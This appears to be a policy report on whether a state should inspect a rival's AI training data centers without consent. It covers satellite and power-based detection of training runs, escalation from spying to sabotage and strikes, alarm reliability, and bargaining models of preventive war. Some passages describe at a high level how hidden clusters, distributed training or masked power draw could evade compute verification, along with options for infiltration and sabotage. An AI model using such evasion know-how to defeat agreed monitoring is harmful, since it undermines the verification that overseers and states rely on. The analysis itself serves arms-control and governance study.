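# Inspecting a Rival's AI Training Facilities Without Consent: The Risk of Escalation and the Agreed Alternatives

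## What a unilateral inspection is and why a state might attempt one

A unilateral inspection is an attempt by one state to find out, without another state's consent, what is happening inside a facility on the other's territory. This report covers facilities that train artificial intelligence. Leading AI models are trained in very large data centers, and major powers increasingly treat those models as a matter of national security. A government that distrusts a rival may therefore want to know what the rival's data centers are doing, and the rival may have good reasons, innocent or not, to keep that secret.

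Suppose state A's analysts notice a large new data center in state B on satellite images, with its own substation and long rows of cooling units. A few weeks later, a single source who worked for a contractor on the site reports that a secret training run has begun there. B describes the site as a commercial cloud facility. If A waits and the report is true, B may finish the model before A has responded. If A asks, B will probably deny the report whether or not it is true. A could also try to inspect the site without B's consent.

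The first half of that story already happens in public. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of the world's large AI data centers, covers a Huawei site at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the usual yardstick), with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Those figures describe capacity, so A would still have to find out what the chips are computing.

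### What the building holds

An AI training facility is a data center with enough specialized chips, power and networking to train a leading AI model. Besides the chips, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists proprietary software, training data and model weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The facility also needs transformers, generators and cooling equipment to keep running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs hundreds of network switches close to the chips and dozens more to connect those switches. The biggest site that Epoch AI tracks, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about fifteen times as much computing hardware as that cluster and can draw 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city the size of San Diego.

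A training run is the computation that produces a model. The chips process an enormous amount of data, repeatedly measuring the error in the model's predictions and adjusting its weights slightly, and they constantly exchange results with one another. "Compute" means the amount of computation this takes, or the chips that supply it. A large run can last months, and *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts each machine's average power draw during a run at 70 to 80 percent of its rated maximum. Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours.

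Rough arithmetic on that run shows how little can be inferred from a building's size. Measured in H100 equivalents, the Hohhot site has about five times as many chips as Meta used. It could in principle repeat the Llama 3 run in eleven days, or take the original 54 days while four fifths of the site served paying customers. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and training compute for leading models has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. If that trend has held, a leading run is now some thirty times larger and would occupy the whole Hohhot site for most of a year. The site is therefore ample for a 2024-class model but marginal for a leading one, so how alarmed A is should depend a good deal on which kind its source meant.

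The building can also do several jobs at once. Epoch AI notes that the data centers it tracks may experiment on, train and deploy models, and engineers plan for this mix. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) models a single site with two clusters behind the same grid connection, one for training and one for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The training cluster is split between frontier runs and smaller batch jobs. A chip that trains a chatbot this month can run a climate simulation or sort drone footage the next, with no change visible from outside.

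Nuclear inspectors have less trouble with this because, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out, computing power is much more dual-use than fissile material, the material used in nuclear bombs. Finding highly enriched uranium where none should be goes most of the way toward establishing a violation, but finding 80,000 AI chips shows only that a site is a data center, not what it is used for. This ambiguity has already played a part in armed conflict. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud facilities in the Middle East, and Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

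### From looking to breaking

State A has seven broad courses open to it. In order of intrusiveness they are:

1. Remote monitoring. A watches from outside B's territory and networks, chiefly by satellite, much as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used images to check what companies had announced about two sites.
2. Human spying. A recruits somebody who works in or around the facility. There are plenty of candidates: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions researchers, operators, ventilation technicians and hardware vendors.
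3. Network intrusion. A breaks into the computers of the operator or its suppliers and reads what it can, such as job schedules, internal messages and purchase orders.
4. A demand for entry, backed by a threat. A tells B to admit inspectors or face sanctions, a blockade or force.
5. Physical entry. A's agents get inside without B's permission. They may not need to climb a fence, since many data centers rent space to several tenants, and Lawfare has warned AI companies abroad to find out who their neighbors are.
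6. Sabotage. A corrupts the training run or disables equipment, hiding its hand if it can.
7. A strike with missiles, drones or bombs.

The order reflects how far A reaches into B's affairs, not how much A learns or how angry B gets. A demand for entry arguably belongs higher. It yields no information unless B gives way, but it obliges B's leaders to respond, possibly in front of their own public, whereas they can say nothing about a quiet theft of files.

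Physical entry is the last step that still counts as inspection. A inspects to learn something, whereas it uses sabotage and strikes to break something. A strike meant to keep B from growing stronger later is a preventive attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, falls entirely outside inspection.

A knows whether it is inspecting B's facility or sabotaging it, but B can judge only by the intruder's methods, which overlap. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study of US-China rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), Jacob Stokes considers how a state might sabotage a rival's system. It could do so "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent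 development of AGI*. A spy would use the same two routes. Brookings also treats covert access as a single danger that could lead to surveillance or manipulation of an AI system. If B's security staff find a stranger's code in their network, they know that someone got in, but they may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to read the logs or wreck the training run until it is too late.

TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Officials and operators told Gladstone about an attack on one American company's AI data center in which the intruders stole intellectual property. Gladstone also heard of an attack on a particular component at a similar site that would have taken the whole facility offline for months had it worked. Both accounts are secondhand and anonymized, and neither intruder was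 checking compliance with an agreement. Still, a defender who has heard both accounts has reason to assume that an intruder means to disable the facility.

Ordinary breakdowns make it harder for B to tell spying from sabotage. If a healthy cluster suffers an unexpected interruption every three hours, a saboteur can pass off damage as a routine fault, and an intruder who only wanted to look can be blamed for a fault that would have happened anyway. This concern is based on how often the machines fail and how much the methods of spying and sabotage overlap; there is no well-documented case of a government mistaking spying for sabotage at an AI facility. But B would have to decide what to do without being sure what A was doing, during a run worth a great deal of money, and a mistake could start an escalation, in which each side answers the other with something stronger.

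### What A might be afraid of

A's source reported a secret training run. Secrecy alone is not an offense, and companies keep training runs quiet for ordinary commercial reasons. A has to work out what it suspects before it chooses how to investigate, because there are at least three possibilities, and evidence that would settle one may be useless for the others.

B might be breaking an agreement. This is the easiest suspicion to check, because an agreement can limit things that inspectors can count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* covers two kinds of breach, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training, such as a run that exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. To prove the first, A needs to show that a site exists and that B should have declared it. To prove the second, A needs to measure the compute used in a run. A doesn't need to know how capable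 the resulting model is to prove either breach.

But B may never have agreed to limit its training runs, and no treaty in force limits them. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, but this set no rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes possible rules, including bans on certain training runs and searches for unmonitored compute, but it is a proposal by researchers. A could therefore obtain conclusive proof of the run its source described and still have no violation to complain of.

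Another fear is that B is seeking a decisive advantage. This fear rests on the expectation, described in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead over its rivals. A state that believes this will care very little whether the training run broke a rule. But A would then need evidence of what the model can do and how B intends to use it, and counting chips provides only indirect evidence of either. Examining the model itself might not help, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings were inadequate for proving anything reliably to another party. Stokes adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither a discrete event nor an observable one, and that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state that acts on this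 suspicion is relying on a forecast, so it should be less confident than a state that has caught a rival exceeding an agreed limit.

Finally, A may fear that B will lose control of a dangerous system, with harm that spreads well beyond B's borders. Stokes rightly treats this as a route by which AGI could upset the balance of power, separate from new military capabilities. The useful evidence here is about safety: what tests B ran, how the system behaved in them, and what keeps it contained. B itself may not have good answers. But B presumably does not want an accident either, so simply asking has the best chance of working for this suspicion. A careless intrusion could also do the most harm here, because an intruder who tampers with a containment system in order to look at it might weaken the containment A is relying on.

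### Verification with consent and without it

Verification means gathering and analyzing information to judge whether parties are complying with an agreement, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007) allows for other sources of obligation, including Security Council decisions, but it too assumes that some obligation exists. The UNIDIR handbook adds that a verification system cannot legally verify compliance by a state that has not joined the treaty. Where no obligation exists, a state that inspects a rival's data center is gathering intelligence, even if it calls the inspection verification.

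A state verifies unilaterally when it uses its own means to check another state's compliance with a treaty. Treaties call these "national technical means", which include satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools. The term's scope is uncertain, and negotiators have preferred to leave it that way. UNIDIR observes that people use it as a euphemism for all of a state's sources, including spies. However, when treaties permit national technical means "in accordance with international law", that condition is supposed to rule out espionage.

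The model here is Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side would use its own technical means, such as satellites, to check the other, and each promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them. The monitoring was unilateral because neither side needed the other's help to point a satellite, but both had agreed to be monitored. State A has no such promise from B about data centers, so B is free to jam A's sensors and to camouflage or bury its facilities, and A cannot treat camouflage as proof of guilt.

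Agreed verification goes further and lets people or instruments inside. An agreed inspection is a visit under rules that the host has accepted. In a challenge inspection, another party names a suspected site and inspectors go there at short notice. Managed access lets the host conceal unrelated secrets while inspectors check what they came to check. All agreed verification depends on the host's consent, even where the rules look strong. The UN experts noted that the International Atomic Energy Agency's special inspections of undeclared nuclear sites would in practice still need the agreement of the state concerned. For AI, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) offers the fairly hopeful judgment that states could verify rules on data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing purpose-built hardware, which B would have to allow.

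No state is publicly known to have forced an inspection of a rival's AI training facility. The closest events are the thefts and attempted sabotage that Gladstone AI heard about and Iran's drone strikes, and none of these was an attempt to check a suspicion. Anyone predicting how B would react therefore has to rely on indirect sources: technical studies of what sensors and inspectors can detect, formal models of suspicion and attack, the historical and legal record of inspections and strikes at other kinds of site, crisis simulations, and proposed rules that nobody has yet adopted. Governments may not be able to predict the reaction much better. In August 2026 Stokes was still recommending that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

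## What can be learned about a training facility from outside

State A can usually tell from outside B's territory whether a large AI data center exists there, and can estimate its compute to within a factor of about one and a half. It can rarely tell what the chips are computing, which is what A most wants to know.

The fullest treatment of the problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a rule on large-scale AI by itself:

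- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the traffic between chips
- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence activities

The first five layers would work properly only if B cooperated. Acting alone, A has only intelligence, meaning human sources, intercepted communications and hacking, and the RAND team rates its effectiveness as "unclear". Baker and colleagues list satellite images, suppliers' records and open sources as supplements rather than layers, because each is either too narrow to settle any part of the question or clearly possible to evade. That standard is strict because they were asking what would catch a major government determined to cheat. The same tools work much better against a B that is merely being private.

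### Finding the building

AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centers need cooling equipment outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

How easily a facility can be detected from outside depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A facility of that size fits in about 2,000 square meters, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers that would normally serve a far bigger building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping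 container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every facility above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish a precise cutoff, but the differences in building size and cooling suggest that there is one near 10 megawatts. A leading training run needs far more than 10,000 chips, so satellites should be able to detect the site if B concentrates the run in one place.

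A training facility should also be visible long before it starts working. At the Huawei site in Hohhot, Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, twenty months later. It inferred that the building was working from a colored blur in images of the site, where the cooling fans were turning. The Federation of American Scientists says a facility usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. It adds that images taken during construction can show details that the roof later hides, such as how many rows of equipment the foundations are laid out for.

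Images can also correct builders' claims. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The developer may have meant something unusual by "steel structures", but anyone relying on the press release would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

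Satellites are much better at examining a known site than at discovering one. The federation's analyst doubts that even very large data centers can be found without a lead, because the buildings are so generic. Some of Amazon's standard buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Analysts usually learn of a site from another source first, as when Epoch AI read about Amazon's Mississippi sites in the *New York Times* and then searched images of the county. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the remainder is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States. But the interval is wide, so even a well-equipped outsider is uncertain how much it has missed.

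Deliberate concealment makes facilities harder to detect, though how much harder is poorly understood. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Baker and colleagues point out that concealment takes more money, more contractors and more people who know the secret, any of whom might talk. Because a facility may be hidden, A learns much less from seeing no large data center than from seeing one.

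### Estimating the compute

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a facility from a photograph. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then use the published specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that, they estimate how much electrical power the computers can use. They divide this figure by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the rest of the server.

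Every step of the estimate can introduce errors. Based on the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice, and Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Hohhot, estimated at 170 megawatts, that margin gives a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. If the same margin applies to the chips, the estimate of 81,000 H100 equivalents becomes a range of 58,000 to 113,000. The real uncertainty is wider, because Epoch AI also had to estimate which Huawei chips the site uses and assumed that the racks were 76 percent full, a figure reported for the whole district. Mistakes are occasionally much larger, as when Epoch AI's analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which they rejected as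 unrealistic for a building of that size.

Electricity records offer a partial check. Data centers draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But A would need B's utilities to cooperate, or would have to steal their records, and other customers also draw a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten mention telephone exchanges, refrigerated buildings and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

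Chip sales offer another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would still be more than enough for a leading training run, which would need only about half as many chips.

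Sales records give less warning than construction does, since Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service about three months after sale. Their advantage over images is that they identify the model of chip. Their main weakness is that they show who bought the chips, not where the chips are now. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an account from unnamed sources of how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained processors that the United States bars from China. According to the account, data centers in countries where the sale was legal installed the chips, and the installations passed inspection. Someone then dismantled the installations and shipped the chips to China. If that account is right, paperwork that was accurate on the day of the inspection became badly misleading once the chips were moved.

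### Working out what the chips are doing

Infrared images can at least show whether a building is operating. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which the warm chillers and transformers distinguish the working parts from the dormant ones. A could infer from a similar pattern over a building in B's territory that the machines inside were running, but not whether they belonged to an AI company, a bitcoin miner or an ordinary cloud provider. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that satellites are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds.

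Training leaves a more distinctive trace, but A would have to get close to measure it. During a run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power, so the whole building's electricity use pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the periods without training. An operator could disguise the pulse, but in small-scale tests the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to produce the same model. These results are strong, but the data came from a model of a data center rather than a real one, and other kinds of work can also produce the regular pulse that the meter detects. The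 larger problem for A is that somebody has to attach the meter to the facility's power supply, which makes it a tool for inspections that B has agreed to.

The remaining source is people. An insider can tell A what a training run is for, which no sensor can reveal, and could do so before construction begins. To show how many people might talk, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Those lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. But B can restrict a sensitive project to a small, closely watched group, and the RAND team expects fewer people to be needed as AI takes over more of the work. Informants also lie, exaggerate and misunderstand what they have seen. A contractor who hears that "training" has started on the site may not know whether it is for a leading model or a routine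 customer job.

Even a very well-placed source's claims need a lot of checking. In August 2026, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke in detail about the company's computing infrastructure and how it trains its models. The newsletter had to check his statements against technical papers, supply-chain data and public disclosures. This showed whether the claims were plausible, but did not establish that they were true.

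Governments may well know more than this suggests. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably clustered at a data center in Inner Mongolia. This is the nearest public parallel to A's position, since one state asserted which chips had trained which model and roughly where. The official declined to say how the government got the information, according to the version in Arab News. It might have come from an excellent source inside the company or from a chain of inferences about smuggled hardware. Nobody outside the government can judge, including the allies A would want to persuade before it acted.

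### Why compute is a weakening sign of capability

Even if A establishes how much compute B used in a training run, A still has to decide whether the resulting model is dangerous, and compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger.

Developers keep finding more efficient algorithms, so reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. If the compute needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a model that takes 80,000 chips today would take 10,000 in three years, which is about the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect. The rate is illustrative, but the downward trend is not in dispute. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement could hold a given capability back indefinitely by limiting compute. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so that others have time to prepare defenses before the same abilities spread.

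It is also hard to say how much compute is too much. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposed agreements that set an outright limit on the computation used to train a model. The strictest limit was 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the loosest 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times higher. Since specialists who all want a limit differ that much, A can't tell from the number of operations whether a training run is dangerous.

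A developer can also gain capability through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The official who accused DeepSeek of using banned chips also said, in the fuller version of the story in the Deccan Herald, that its model had probably relied on distillation. Some of the model's ability would then come from compute that other companies had used, and an estimate based on DeepSeek's chips alone would understate what the model could do.

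Distributed training makes it harder to trace a training run to a building. Developers are getting better at spreading a run across many smaller clusters, and when they do, A has to look for many unremarkable sites instead of one enormous one. Baker and colleagues think this would badly weaken inspections of suspect sites but do less harm to methods that rely on people, because a scattered project may involve more people.

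Compute is still a useful signal. The RAND team notes that even after DeepSeek's efficiency gains, the most advanced models took thousands of specialized chips and billion-dollar budgets. If A fears that B will leap ahead of everyone, it can reasonably watch for very large facilities. But finding none should reassure A less each year if it fears a system that is dangerous without being the world's best.

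### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose A's intelligence agencies combine all their evidence about a site and either raise an alarm or stay quiet. How far A should trust an alarm depends on three numbers. The prior is the chance of a secret run, as judged before the alarm, say 5 percent. The detection rate is the share of real secret runs that set off the alarm, say 80 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that set it off, say 10 percent. These figures are invented, because no intelligence service publishes its error rates, but the last two would be respectable for a question this hard.

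Now picture 1,000 sites like the one A is worried about. Fifty have a secret run, and the alarm catches 40 of them. The other 950 are innocent, and the alarm goes off at 95 of those. That makes 135 alarms, of which 40 are right:

40 / (40 + 95) = 0.296, or about 30 percent.

An alarm that catches four out of five secret runs is therefore wrong seven times out of ten. There are nineteen innocent sites for every guilty one, so even a modest error rate among the innocent swamps the real cases. The answer changes a great deal with the prior:

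| Prior chance of a secret run | Correct alarms per 1,000 sites | False alarms per 1,000 sites | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Two advisers could interpret the same alarm very differently, one at 7 percent and the other at 89, only because they started with different opinions of B. The prior is largely a political judgment, and it is easy to get wrong. For example, A would count the same evidence twice if it raised its prior because of the contractor's report and then treated that report as part of the alarm.

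Better instruments help more than having more confidence in one's own analysts. With the error rates that Kimpson and colleagues found for a single five-minute reading, and the same 5 percent prior, an alarm would be right 83 percent of the time. Most of that gain comes from cutting false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent, not from detecting more runs. A second alarm from a separate source with the original error rates would raise the probability of a run from 30 percent to 77 percent, provided the two sources are independent. If the satellite analysts looked at the site because the informant had named it, and interpreted an ambiguous image in light of what the informant said, the second alarm gives A much less new evidence.

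A state that searches widely will get false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate, a state that screened them all would get about 34 to 133 alarms even if no secret training run existed.

If A has a 30 percent chance of being right, its response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking B for an explanation is sensible at 30 percent, and arguably at 5. Strikes on the same evidence would, on average, hit an innocent facility seven times out of ten. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly strong responses to ambiguous findings: request clarification, investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive checks, demand that the computers be switched off temporarily, and impose partial penalties. These responses assume an agreement, and without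 one A can do little more than ask and keep looking.

Construction gives A time to prepare. The twenty months between land clearing and the first working building at Hohhot were long enough to recruit independent sources, put questions to the other government or negotiate some form of access. The most important evidence, about what the chips are computing, can only appear once a training run is under way, and the run may be over within weeks or months. If A only watches during construction, it will probably have to decide how to respond based on one ambiguous warning, with very little time to check it.

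## What formal models say about suspicion, inspection and attack

Suppose State A has an alarm about State B that has a 30 percent chance of being right, and perhaps only weeks to act on it. A can use a formal model to see what its choice depends on, but not to find out whether B is guilty. The modeler writes down who moves when, what each side knows and how much it values each outcome, then works out what both would do if they calculated correctly.

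### Why a state might fight before a rival overtakes it

War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle they would almost always both prefer some settlement to fighting. In a 1995 article, *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that their relative power is about to change. Robert Powell developed this point in 2006, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his work as the standard example of bargaining that fails even when both sides have complete information.

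A made-up example shows how that can happen. Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the winner takes everything in both years, each side loses 10 by fighting, and A has a 60 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 110 to A (0.6 × 200 − 10) and 70 to B (0.4 × 200 − 10). A peaceful split of 120 to 80 would leave each 10 better off than war would.

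But B will be much stronger next year, when A's chance of winning will be only 10 percent. A war would then be worth nothing to A (0.1 × 100 − 10), so B will have no reason to give A anything. The most that B can hand over before then is this year's 100, which is less than the 110 A expects from fighting now. B would promise another 20 next year, but A wouldn't believe it, because nothing will make B keep the promise once it is strong. So A attacks, although both sides know that a better deal exists and neither has misjudged the other.

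Fairly small changes to these numbers would prevent the war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 30 percent, A could count on getting at least 20 next year, for a total of 120. If each side lost 25 by fighting, war now would be worth 95 to A, and B could keep the peace by giving A this year's 100. A slow shift in power is also less dangerous than a sudden one, since B can compensate A in stages, and a temporary shift gives A some hope of recovering. The pressure to attack therefore depends on how large the shift would be, how fast it would come, how long it would last, and what an attack would achieve and what losses it would bring.

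In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed their own framework of variables and applied it to three AGI scenarios. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If that is right, A may be more likely to attack B's data centers when A is ahead than when it is behind.

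Leaders' beliefs about AI strongly affect whether the AI race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the RAND paper's answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter adds that this puts government advisers in an awkward position, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

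In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that leaders would be mistaken to expect AGI to bring military dominance. His reason is that a state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones or factories are. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

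To escape retaliation, B would have to destroy A's nuclear forces in one strike or defend itself almost perfectly. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile. That takes thousands of steps, which B could never rehearse under real conditions, and A could make it harder by adding decoys and moving its weapons at random. Even a near-perfect missile defense would not be enough, because A could smuggle bombs into B's territory. Fearon therefore argues that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage that would justify a preemptive attack. He accepts that states might rush to rebuild their deterrents in dangerous ways, and that mutual fear in a crisis could lead to disaster. His argument is also much less reassuring for a state without a secure nuclear arsenal.

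Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume is about what leaders expect, whether or not they are right. Leaders who think that falling behind in AI threatens their state's survival may see very strong reasons to attack, even if the weapon they fear is impossible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger.

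Fearon and Mueller can both be right. Fearon's argument gives A's leaders reason to be less afraid, but it only keeps the peace if they accept it. Mueller is fairly optimistic that states will avoid large wars, because the losses they bring are so obvious. He worries more about small or deniable attacks, since the attacker may expect to escape blame and the victim's threats to retaliate are less believable. The same is true of a secret inspection, so B's threats may do little to deter it. Mueller advises against clandestine preventive operations unless a state is confident that they are worthwhile and is ready for the consequences of exposure.

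### When A can believe a promise of restraint

B could try to reassure A by promising not to use its AI against A's vital interests. Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examined when such a promise would be credible. They write about the United States as the developer, but their games would work for any pair of rivals. With B as the developer, the order of moves is:

1. Chance decides whether B is restrained or aggressive. B knows which it is, while A knows only the odds. B then sends a signal of restraint, which may cost it something.
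2. A sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If A attacks, both sides bear the cost of the war and the game ends.
3. If A holds back, B obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive B gains from doing so, while a restrained B gains nothing. Either way, A would lose more than it would have lost in a war.

Patell and Guest solved four versions of this game, which differ in when B pays for its signal.

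| Signal | When B pays | Example | Can it reassure A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running a base abroad | No |
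| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

Suppose an aggressive B would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. If B burns 30 today as a gesture of goodwill, it loses that money whatever it does next, so exploitation is still worth 100 more than restraint. An aggressive B would pay the 30 to avoid being attacked first, so A learns nothing from the gesture about which kind of B it faces. If B instead makes a promise that would cost 120 to break, even an aggressive B does better by keeping it, and A no longer needs to know which kind it faces.

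The penalty also has to hurt B after it has become far more powerful, when it may care little about its reputation or about sums that look enormous today. B's intentions could change too, if only because its leaders change. In the version of the game that allows for this, A holds back only if the chance that a restrained B turns aggressive is no higher than A's loss from war divided by its loss if B exploited its advantage. If A would lose 40 from war and 200 from exploitation, that chance has to be 20 percent or less.

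That may be less demanding than it sounds because, as Patell and Guest point out, A may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that B will get one. If A gives even odds that such an advantage is possible, that B would get it, and that B would then abuse its power, the overall chance is one in eight, already below 20 percent. Modest reassurance might therefore be enough for a rival that is unsure, though not for one that is convinced of all three.

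Promises don't remove the need for inspection. The strongest commitment that Patell and Guest consider is for B to build AI systems that cannot or will not help it overpower another state. To trust this commitment, A would have to know that B was not hiding other advanced systems, which might require tracking much of the compute in B's territory.

### Strike, inspect or wait

When B's promises do not settle the matter, A must choose between attacking, inspecting and doing nothing. Let *p* be the chance that A's suspicion is right, *L* the loss that a strike would avert if the suspicion is right, *C* A's loss from striking, and *K* the loss from inspecting first, including any retaliation. The payoff from doing nothing is set at zero.

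A strike costs *C* whether or not B is guilty, and averts the loss only if B is guilty, so on average it is worth *pL* − *C*. If A inspects first, the inspection is perfect and A strikes only when it confirms the suspicion, the result is worth *p*(*L* − *C*) − *K*. Inspecting is better than striking when

*K* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

The right-hand side is the chance that B is innocent multiplied by what A loses by striking. This product is the average loss A avoids by not attacking innocent facilities.

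If *p* = 0.3, *L* = 200 and *C* = 40, striking at once is worth 60 − 40 = 20. Inspecting first is worth 48 − *K*, so it is better than striking at once if *K* is below 28. The values of *L* and *C* are invented and in arbitrary units, but 0.3 is roughly the chance that A's alarm is right.

*K* depends heavily on how A inspects. Suppose a quiet network intrusion costs 5 to carry out, and B has a 40 percent chance of discovering it and imposing 25 in retaliation. *K* is then 15. Forcing a way in costs 10, and B is certain to notice and retaliate, so *K* is 35. When *K* is that high, A does better to strike without inspecting. If B consents to the inspection, it has nothing to retaliate against. A's costs are then perhaps 3 for the inspectors and 5 for letting B inspect A's sites in return, so *K* falls to 8.

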